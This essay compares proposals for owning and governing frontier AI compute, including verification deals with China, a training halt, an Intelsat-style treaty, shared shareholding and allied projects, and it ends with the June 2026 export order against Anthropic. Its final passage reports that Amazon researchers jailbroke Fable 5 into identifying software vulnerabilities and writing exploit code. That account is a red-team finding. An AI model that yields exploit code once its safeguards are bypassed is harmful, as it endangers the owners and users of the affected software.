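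### Who settles a dispute

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, argues that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan explains at length how each side can see what the other's chips are doing and wreck the other's compute, but it has no procedure for deciding what companies may do with the chips while the deal lasts.

The critic's main example comes from the story. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while it is in use. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed because their safety checks depend on studying a model before its release. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this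 sort of contest, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are meant to do.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even without one. The critic answered that the gap would stop governments from signing, and that China might trigger the destruction on purpose if its economy came to depend less on AI than America's did. The critic also found the comparison with nuclear deterrence weak, because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

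The critic has the stronger argument, although the gap looks possible to fill. Negotiators could agree on lesser penalties, such as suspending one site's licence or idling an equal number of chips on both sides while experts investigate. Agreeing on who casts the deciding vote would be harder, since neither country would want to be outvoted.

Private owners need such a procedure even more than governments do. The Chinese company in the example was doing lawful research until two politicians ended it over the phone, and it had nobody to appeal to. No national court could overturn a bargain between the US and Chinese governments, although the paper suggests that courts could act as a "backstop" when a regulator does a bad job.

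Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification also doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with military links. Friedman thinks Plan A wins China over by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. These algorithms are also trade secrets of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the US government would be offering China property it does not own.

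### Whether a president can deliver the companies

China would want to know whether the president can make American companies obey. The scenario's reply to Krier argues that presidents already have more than enough power, since they can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or destroy its revenue with export controls. Events in June 2026 lend this some support. The Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes these actions as a de facto licensing scheme.

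But those interventions only delayed or limited the release of products. Plan A would have the same companies stop training, move their chips, publish their code, admit Chinese inspectors and accept limits for a decade. A commenter on the reply to Krier added that a president who used such powers would use up a great deal of political capital and might lose in court. The Constitution may also restrict inspections of private property. Plan A lists domestic governance among the parts of its scenario that are especially uncertain.

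In August 2026 the same team set out a more gradual route. In *AI 2040* the international deal comes before any serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to regulate American companies first and extend the rules to China later. The team thinks the government could require companies to slow down today, with almost no preparation, though some of its proposals may need Congress. It offers four options:

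- a temporary pause, for instance by making companies use all their compute for inference;
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish;
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a limit on the risk a company may create, which independent assessors would estimate.

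Under the minimum shares, a company could lose control of its pace and still earn money. If a developer had divided its compute evenly between inference and research, as OpenAI did in 2025, the share for paying customers would rise from 50% to 70% and the share for private research would fall from 50% to 5%. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee could check the split without the government owning any chips.

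The scheme would not satisfy China as it stands. The team expects an international version to need stronger monitoring hardware, because a state can tamper with equipment in ways a company probably would not. Still, a president who already had inspectors working in American data centres could offer China a system with a track record. This idea has some support inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. But those employees do not control the companies, and investors have more to lose.

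### What inspectors could read

Monitoring equipment that can tell training from inference has to be close to the data. The critic of the AI Futures Project argues that Plan A's network taps would let governments read the contents of inference as plain text. By the 2030s in the story, most business, engineering and political strategy involves asking an AI for help, so a government with this access could read nearly everything.

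Plan A is meant to make research public and keep inference private, but the critic thinks inference would have little protection. Under "zero data retention", a company keeps no record of what its customers ask. Plan A would allow this in full on at most 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide and in a weaker, probabilistic form on another 100 million. Up to 100 billion would have no such protection. At those caps, about 0.1% of the compute would have either form of protection. The critic adds that the deal has no penalty for a government that drops the protection altogether.

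An author replied that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of inference were private, and asked whether any rival plan would lead to less surveillance. In the reply to Krier, the authors also argue that the US government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would extend this power to the public and foreign governments. They have training code in mind. If the taps also carried customers' questions, a bank or a defence contractor would worry that China could see as much as Washington, and the data centre's owner could lose such customers even though it kept all its chips.

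Some of the privacy problem may be avoidable. *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges the problem and suggests using AI systems as auditors, because the people in charge can wipe an AI's memory after an inspection. Ordinary devices could largely stay outside the system. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could link together in secret. This argument would weaken if production of consumer hardware grew enormously.

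### Government control without a deal

The reader who argued that a deal with China rules out private ownership complained that the scenario never considers a government takeover. It comes close to one in Plan B, a course it advises against. The US government merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the major laboratories into a single project under the president's ultimate control. Plan B includes no deal with China. Other countries ask how they can verify that the United States is keeping its word, and get no satisfactory answer because Washington refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

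In Plan C the companies remain separate, and talks with China fail over the same refusal. In all three scenarios, then, a deal depends on whether the United States admits inspectors, and government control of the companies does not secure one. The story proves nothing about what governments would do, but it points to a weakness in the reader's argument. Nationalisation would transfer the right to exclude inspectors from the companies to a government that has its own military secrets to protect.

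The reader wanted the authors to consider a government takeover combined with a treaty, but Plan B does not combine the two. They say only that nationalisation is not the best response, and that the government would find it harder to bully companies under Plan A than it does now. Officials can currently use export controls to block a model, and the public cannot judge whether that model was more dangerous than its competitors.

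Krier nonetheless calls Plan A "de facto" nationalisation, and at least one commenter agreed. The companies would keep their income and shares, but governments would decide much of how they used their chips. Anyone who thinks ownership essentially means control will agree with Krier.

### A halt instead of a managed pace

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop frontier training instead of pacing it. Its draft agreement of November 2025 caps training at 10^24 operations, which existing models have exceeded. Plan A's ceiling depends on what a model can do and starts rising within a year or so.

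Both plans would gather chips into monitored sites, but the institute's rule covers much smaller holdings. It applies to anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents, whereas the count in *AI 2040* leaves out holdings below about 2,800, a threshold 175 times as high. At the prices in the scenario, 16 would cost about $100,000. Some university departments and small companies, as well as Amazon and Oracle, would therefore have to move their chips to a monitored site or get rid of them. The institute needs the low limit because even a small hidden cluster could eventually reach the low ceiling it sets. It proposes to build up to the full regime in stages.

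Both plans let an owner keep legal title to chips in a monitored site. US law generally compensates owners more readily when the government takes their property than when it forbids a profitable use. A company that kept its chips but could not use them for the work it bought them for might therefore have a weaker claim to compensation than one whose data centre the government had seized.

*AI 2040* includes its own version of a halt, called Plan S, and says this plan might turn out better than Plan A because it is simpler, so regulators would be less likely to botch it. *AI 2040* still favors a managed pace, arguing that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and give way to another race. Researchers would also have learned less about alignment by then, because they would have had only weaker models to study.

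### Why the two burden owners differently

A halt might increase a developer's profits at first. Suppose a company uses half its compute for inference and half for research and training. After a halt, it can use all of it for inference. In the story of Plan S, the amount of AI available to users roughly doubles. If the company has twice as much to sell, its revenue rises as long as the price falls by less than half, and it no longer has to pay for training new models.

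Without better models to sell, an AI company cannot grow as fast as investors expected when they bought its shares, and its highest-paid researchers have little to do. The institute's ceiling would, however, protect today's leaders from new competitors, because no newcomer could legally train a rival to the best existing models. Under Plan A, the leaders' products keep improving, but they must publish their methods and compete with dozens of other companies that use them.

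Cloud companies and chip makers would have more to fear from a halt. They have built sites on the scale of Colossus 2 because they expect each generation of models to need more training than the last, and a halt would remove that demand. Under Plan A, training runs get larger for years and the total stock of chips multiplies. A company such as Oracle might therefore lobby for Plan A's managed pace, while a leading developer might prefer a halt because it has the most valuable secrets to lose.

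The losses also come at different times. Most of the losses from a halt come when it begins, so a government that wanted to compensate owners could do so once. Under Plan A, an owner's losses depend on every later decision to raise the ceiling or ban a method. Owners could sue or lobby over each decision, and *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that companies would press risk assessors to find their systems safe. But companies would have a reason to want the deal to survive, since every rise in the ceiling would let them sell something new.

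## The view that ownership itself should be shared between countries

Plan A and the institute's halt would both leave American data centres under American ownership. China could inspect them, but would have no claim on what they earned or produced. Some writers would make the foreign power a part-owner instead. A part-owner receives income, may have a vote and loses money if the project fails, so it has reason to want the project to survive. The owners could be governments that have signed a treaty, anyone who buys shares in an ordinary company, or both, as in a satellite network of the 1960s.

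### Intelsat and Comsat

In 1961 the US government had to decide who should own a global system of communications satellites. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign powers. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to take too long. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company under some government influence, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Half of Comsat's shares went to telephone companies and other carriers, and half went to the public. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors. The share offering raised $200 million, and investors wanted more shares than Comsat had to sell.

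Comsat held the American stake in Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States founded in 1964 with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Members contributed capital, paid to use the satellites and shared the returns. Each country's share of the votes depended on its telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. That share would shrink as new members joined, but could never fall below 50.5%, so the United States always had a veto.

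The allies had some power too. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, which it could get only with European help. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over a budget, a contract or a launch, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, which Canada, Japan and Australia held between them. European countries could therefore delay these decisions but not veto them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

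Comsat managed the network and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969. So a treaty organisation can work even when private shareholders hold a country's stake in it.

Comsat's privileged position did not last. The United States had obtained its majority quickly by agreeing to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40% and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat. An AI company that held its country's stake would run the same risk, because its government could trade away the company's position for something else it wanted.

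AI also differs from satellites in ways that weaken the precedent. Governments had developed much of the satellite technology, whereas companies own nearly all AI chips. Forethought expects AGI to matter far more to armed forces than satellites did. Intelsat's members owned the ground stations on their own soil, so no government could have seized the whole system by sending police to a few buildings.

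### A treaty organisation for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill has drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", which would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill favours the idea only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

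The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

Ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, what values to train into the models, when to deploy a model and how to enforce the agreement. The nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass them. No group of countries could reach two-thirds without the United States, so it could block enforcement against itself.

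The allies could lose their veto if companies buy the whole 23% and the treaty counts only voting shares. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or about 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone as well. The main proposal guards against this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement, and Japanese or German negotiators would be wise to restore it.

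China could join as an ordinary member, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this easier. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it would need the support of other countries to block a major decision. It would also have to seek approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. That threshold is a thousand times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, but China's most ambitious projects would still depend on the approval of an organisation with an American majority.

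The design includes both kinds of guarantee. Members accept the limit on training. Countries in good standing can pay to use the models, and members promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Countries that refuse the terms lose all AI-related trade.

The plan is harsher on private owners than Plan A. The organisation would own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them. A company such as OpenAI could earn fees and buy non-voting shares, but it could no longer build and sell its own frontier models. Its shareholders would still own the company, but it would have lost much of what made it valuable.

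### Shares that foreigners can buy

The philosopher Bostrom argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that a treaty organisation may be unnecessary if foreigners can buy shares in AI companies. Under his model, one or more of these companies would sell shares to governments, investment funds and individuals around the world. Rivals such as China could buy too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. In a preface to a later version, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", since anyone can already buy shares in several large AI companies and their suppliers.

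The companies would keep their chips, models and profits. The host government would regulate them and could forbid a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. The United States' main promise to foreigners would be to leave the companies' property alone, whereas in Plan A it promises China that it will restrict its companies.

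Bostrom argues that sharing ownership between countries would be fairer than a US government project, which would shut out the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. His paper compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a US government project scores 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake. The difference is small, and people in poor countries would have very little influence under either arrangement.

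Shareholders' voting power need not match their share of the profits. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C. The company might reserve class C for its founders and other key parties.

### What a 20% stake would secure

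Suppose a rival government buys 20% of such a company, whose chips are all in the United States. The company has a billion shares, divided as follows:

| Class | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Votes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the rival buys 200 million class A shares, it is entitled to 20% of the dividends but has only 1.7% of the votes. If it accepts the framework and the company lets it buy a fifth of each class, it has 20% of the votes. The other shareholders could still outvote it on everything, unless the company's rules required a majority of more than 80%.

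If the company earns $100 billion, pays the 21% federal tax on profits and distributes the rest, the rival receives $15.8 billion. The US Treasury receives $21 billion, though it owns no shares, and might tax the rival's dividend as well. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might prefer an Intelsat because their share of its profits could escape American tax.

The rival would also receive the information listed companies must publish, such as accounts and warnings about major risks. It might ask for a seat on the board, but the US committee that reviews foreign investments can block a purchase or limit the buyer's votes and access to information. Accounts would be a poor way to enforce a limit on training because they come out every three months, and Colossus 2 could pass the institute's ceiling in eleven minutes.

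In a crisis, the stake would give the rival no control over the chips. If the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign customers and run military work, the company would have to obey or challenge the order in an American court. The rival could object at the next shareholders' meeting but could not block the order. The US government could also freeze the rival's shares, much as Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

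A milder case arose in June 2026. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* that Anthropic gave European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Claude Mythos 5 model. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, an order it lifted on 1 July. A European shareholding in Anthropic would not have exempted anyone, because the order was based on users' nationality.

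The stake is therefore a weak substitute for a guarantee of limits or access, but it does change the rival's motives. A government that expects $15.8 billion a year from a company has less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom accepts that shares are not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though they might make those projects smaller or less urgent. A president who wanted China to stop training would still need a treaty requiring it.

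### An American project with allied partners

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would give foreign partners no votes. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allies share the cost. Allies that pay more receive more of the technology and get their aircraft sooner. Belfield notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

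In the AI version, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly buy the next generation of chips and use them to train a frontier model. The data centres would be in the United States, and its security agencies would protect them. Belfield considers giving each ally a vote, but expects the US government to refuse because it could be outvoted or the project could become deadlocked. The US government would instead consult its partners and then decide.

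The companies would share the profits. Belfield thinks the project needs their willing help, and that buying them out would cost trillions of dollars. If the first stage went well, the project would get priority access to new chips, and perhaps eventually all of them. Private developers could still legally compete, but they would then lack the hardware and have to join the project or settle for smaller models.

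The allies have no votes, but the project could send a copy of the finished model to a licensed company or public agency in each country, under monitoring to prevent theft and misuse. It could also pass on its older chips. If Washington later cut off online access, a Japanese agency with its own copy and chips could keep using the model, though it would receive no newer ones. The agency would then be better off than a shareholder with 20% of the votes but no copy or chips on its own soil.

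Belfield would exclude China from the project and considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable, but suggests showing China edited versions of the project's risk assessments. Involving several governments and companies would make it harder to hide a large training run or plan a surprise attack, so China might find the project less threatening than a purely American one.

### A partnership without the superpowers

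Countries that distrust an American promise could build and own a frontier model themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and computing but are too small to compete alone. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

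The members would pool their data centres, share the costs and license the resulting models among themselves. A country's access might depend on how much money, computing power, data or talent it contributed. Member governments would supervise the project but leave its managers free to run it. The partnership could start on rented chips, but Abecassis and colleagues propose moving it off foreign-owned hardware as far as possible, because a foreign owner could cut off its access.

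Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates what it would take to catch up with the American companies. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and stresses that the numbers are rough:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters on side | 80 |
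| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
| Use of American coding agents at the start | 3 |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Abecassis and colleagues estimate tens of billions for infrastructure, and project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. The estimates differ partly because Leicht's includes years of experiments and AI agents doing much of the research, as well as the training runs. Abecassis and colleagues also hope that better methods will let the partnership compete with less hardware, which Leicht thinks is unlikely. The five large data centres that the EU plans for 2027 would hold a little over 500,000 chips, about a sixth of Leicht's total.

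Leicht's $500 billion budget might not be enough. It averages $125 billion a year, while Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. Leicht argues that his project could manage with less because it would not have to serve billions of customers, but it would be trying to overtake companies with far more money.

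Governments would pay for most of Leicht's project and own the company that ran it. If the project succeeded, they could sell part of the company to private investors. A member that left early would lose the money it had put in, which would discourage the United States from luring members away one at a time with better offers. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too heavily on Washington to be reliable partners at first.

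The partnership would still depend partly on the United States because it would need American chips. Leicht suggests that members threaten to withhold the Dutch machines and other supplies that Nvidia's manufacturers need. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he does not expect the plan to happen and that, for now, he would rather these countries secure access to American AI.

### Protection against seizure

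The foreign owners' main worry is that the host will take everything once the project becomes valuable enough. The designs give them different kinds of protection:

| | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment | Allied partnership | Bridge-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute | The treaty organisation | Private companies | Governments and companies jointly | Member states or their joint company |
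| Who votes | Member states, by equity | Shareholders, by class of share | The US government decides | Member states |
| Who may use it | Members, and paying customers in good standing | Customers, subject to the host's rules | Partners, online or with a licensed copy | Members, under licence |
| What private investors keep | Contracts and non-voting shares | Ownership, profits and votes | Profits from taking part | Contracts, and perhaps shares later |
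| What deters seizure | Sites abroad, off switches and divided models | Law, influential shareholders and sites abroad | Allies' power to withdraw | No single host; members still need US chips |

Placing some of a company's data centres abroad reduces what the United States could gain by seizing those on its own soil. Suppose the company's value is spread evenly across its data centres, and other countries would respond to a seizure by taking the ones on their soil. If foreigners own 20% of the company and every data centre is in the United States, seizure raises the American share from 80% to 100%. With a fifth of the data centres abroad, the American share stays at 80%, and with half abroad it falls to 50%. The United States gains from seizure only if the share of the company that foreigners own is larger than the share of its data centres located abroad.

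Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would own 52% of the organisation and host half of its computing, so seizing the American sites would leave it only two percentage points worse off. But a government may care more about controlling superintelligence than about money, and it could run a stolen model on other chips. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the model and dividing it among the founders, if technically feasible, so that nobody could run it without the consent of two-thirds of them.

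Off switches would give foreign owners a further defence. In Bostrom's version, several countries hold digital keys, and the American data centres keep running only while enough of them send regular signals. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, six would have to stop sending before the machines shut down, so no single country could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. But the chips would still be in American buildings, where engineers could try to disable the switches before the government acted against the other owners. The switches would protect those owners only if the hardware could resist tampering.

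Bostrom also relies on the shareholders. If politicians and rich investors in many countries, including the United States, own shares, they will oppose a seizure that threatens their property. Their opposition might restrain a government that wanted the profits, but it would do less to restrain one that feared losing a war.

Under Belfield's proposal, the allies would have the weakest protection, because the data centres would all be in the United States. The allies could leave the project and stop supplying chips and chip-making machines. That threat would matter while the United States needed more hardware, but much less once it had enough to build AGI.

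### Delay, leaks and concentrated power

Treaty organisations take time to set up. Intelsat took two years to go from the American law to a signed agreement, even though the United States negotiated with only a small group of allies and postponed the hardest questions. Forethought recommends the same negotiating approach for AGI. Bostrom replies that a company can start at once and receive treaty protection later. Belfield would begin with a pilot project and expand it only if it worked.

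Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would cost the bridge powers at least another $100 billion, as chips became scarcer and American companies pulled further ahead. He expected that by the time governments had agreed to pay $600 billion, the project would need about $1 trillion.

Sharing ownership of a project could also spread its secrets. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule out a multinational project. Forethought would give full technical access only to a few founding members. Belfield points out that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, but also mentions Klaus Fuchs, the physicist with British citizenship who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Bostrom thinks a company could keep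 secrets better than an international laboratory with staff from all over the world.

These answers work best for a project among friendly countries. China would want to know a lot about an American project before relying on it, and the more it learned, the more easily it could copy the work. A passive shareholding avoids this problem because it gives China very little information. Leaks are part of the plan for the bridge powers. Leicht wants them to hire researchers from American companies, and calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage.

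A single dominant project could also put too much power in too few hands. Forethought lists this among its main reservations about its own proposal, especially when the alternative is well-regulated private companies. MacAskill answers that countries that fear one another will insist on checks and balances. The draft treaty would also let members forbid training the AI to be loyal to any one country or person. Belfield replies that only four or five companies can compete at the frontier anyway. He would rely on Congress and the courts to oversee the project that replaced them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but expects a private company and its government to restrain each other.

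MacAskill's answer depends on the allies having a real veto, so the requirement missing from the draft treaty matters. Under Belfield's proposal, the allies would have no veto, and their main check on an American president would be to withdraw. The bridge-power partnership would spread power more widely by adding another frontier developer, but that might also speed up the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope the new developer would put trustworthiness ahead of beating its competitors, but admit that joint ownership does not guarantee this. If the partnership succeeded, the United States and China could no longer limit frontier training by agreement between themselves, and would have to persuade the partnership's members to accept the same ceiling.

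## The view that compute should stay private without binding guarantees

Most of the plans so far would limit what the United States could later do with American data centres, but a fourth camp would leave those decisions open. Companies would keep their chips and models and sell to foreigners when it was profitable, while governments cooperated through declarations and talks that any of them could abandon without breaking international law. This is close to current US policy. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, who runs the State Department's work on AI supply chains, told partner countries to treat AI mainly as an opportunity, not as something to restrict, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

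### Reasons not to sign anything binding

A treaty takes years to negotiate, and AI would change in the meantime. Agreeing on Intelsat took two years, and at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, computing capacity would grow more than sixfold in that time. If negotiators divided up only the chips that existed when talks began, their agreement would cover less than a sixth of total capacity by the time they finished.

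Even ordinary regulations can be short-lived. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the Biden administration's four-month-old caps on compute exports, along with its controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A treaty would have been harder to drop, which is an advantage only if its terms still make sense. But a treaty can let a designated body revise its limits, as Plan A does with its ceiling on training. The speed of change is therefore a stronger argument against fixed limits than against treaties.

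Investors are another worry. A data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and people who expect a foreign government to claim part of it may put their money elsewhere. How much they would lose depends on the terms. Suppose a site has 100 units of computing capacity and costs $80 to finance and run. At a market price of $1 a unit, the owner makes $20. Now suppose a treaty reserves 20 units for a foreign government at $1 each, whatever happens to the market:

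| Market price per unit | Profit with no guarantee | Profit if the foreign government may rent 20 units | Profit if it must rent 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | −$30 | −$30 | −$20 |
| $1 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $2 | $120 | $100 | $100 |

An option to rent costs the owner $20 in a shortage and brings in nothing in a glut, so investors would want payment for it. An obligation to rent costs the same in a shortage but reduces the loss in a glut, so a cautious lender might welcome it. Companies already make such commitments to one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until 2029 for capacity in xAI's Colossus cluster, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Investors will evidently build data centres that somebody else has a claim on if that party pays.

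The best argument for this view may be that companies have their own reasons to keep serving foreign customers. A supplier that cuts off some customers will find it harder to sell to others. In 2025, after new American tariffs had alarmed Europe, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Its European customers would then have a rich American company on their side in an American court.

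### Sales, declarations and talks

The US government has tried several arrangements of this kind. An executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up a programme to sell American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, software and security, which the government can support with loans and guarantees. The packages must still comply with export controls, so the government can stop a sale that it is helping to finance. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, invited other countries to partner with the United States in building AI.

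Pax Silica is an American initiative on the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a declaration for other governments to sign. The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, according to the text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. A signatory that tries and fails hasn't broken this commitment, and the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new policy on semiconductors.

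At a second summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a further statement on AI. They agreed to explore exporting AI technology together and to expand access to computing, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but finds few concrete results. These include a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up shipments through Panama, neither of which gives members any computing power.

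In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord. No foreign government is a party to it, so none would have a legal claim if a company ignored it.

Talks with China have also produced little in writing. The US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026)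 that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these steps limits anyone's compute, but a channel for incidents is still useful and needs neither inspectors nor a new law.

### Dependence in both directions

Leicht argues that mutual dependence in the supply chain can secure a country's access without a written guarantee, because the United States has reason not to cut off countries whose products it needs. As examples, AI Frontiers cites the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all contribute to the production of advanced chips, and Britain, which has much of the world's capacity for testing AI. It also cites companies such as Sweden's Lovable, which build products on American models and so bring American developers revenue and data. AI Frontiers recommends that Europe strengthen its position by building data centres quickly, since those developers are short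 of computing power.

American companies are adding to this dependence themselves. Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future* (2026) covers a session where the chief executive of Micron, a memory-chip maker, said the company plans to open a $2.75 billion plant in Gujarat.

This protection works better against a long embargo than a short one. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, the Dutch manufacturer would start losing sales at once, but American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, and the shortage would come later. The threat of such a cutoff would therefore do little to deter a president who wanted to withhold a model for a few weeks.

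It also offers less to China than to America's allies. Pax Silica ties its members' supply chains together, but the declaration calls for reducing "coercive dependencies", and NE Global describes balancing China's influence over critical minerals as a central purpose. Beijing's bargaining power will shrink as the initiative succeeds.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment propose a compute coalition to address the allies' main weakness, which is that they have little frontier compute. A coalition that put chips on allied soil would make a sudden cutoff harder, since South Korea's government could physically protect a data centre in South Korea but not one in Indiana. The data centre would still need a model to run. With an open-weight model, it could keep working through almost any dispute with Washington. To run the best model from Anthropic or OpenAI, South Korea would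 need the consent of both the company and the US government.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in a scheme called Project Glasswing. They would use it to find and repair software weaknesses.

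Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Until further notice, it would need a licence to export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country.

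Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Americans therefore lost Fable 5 because of an order about foreigners, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended this. It says officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

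The government acted after a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known.

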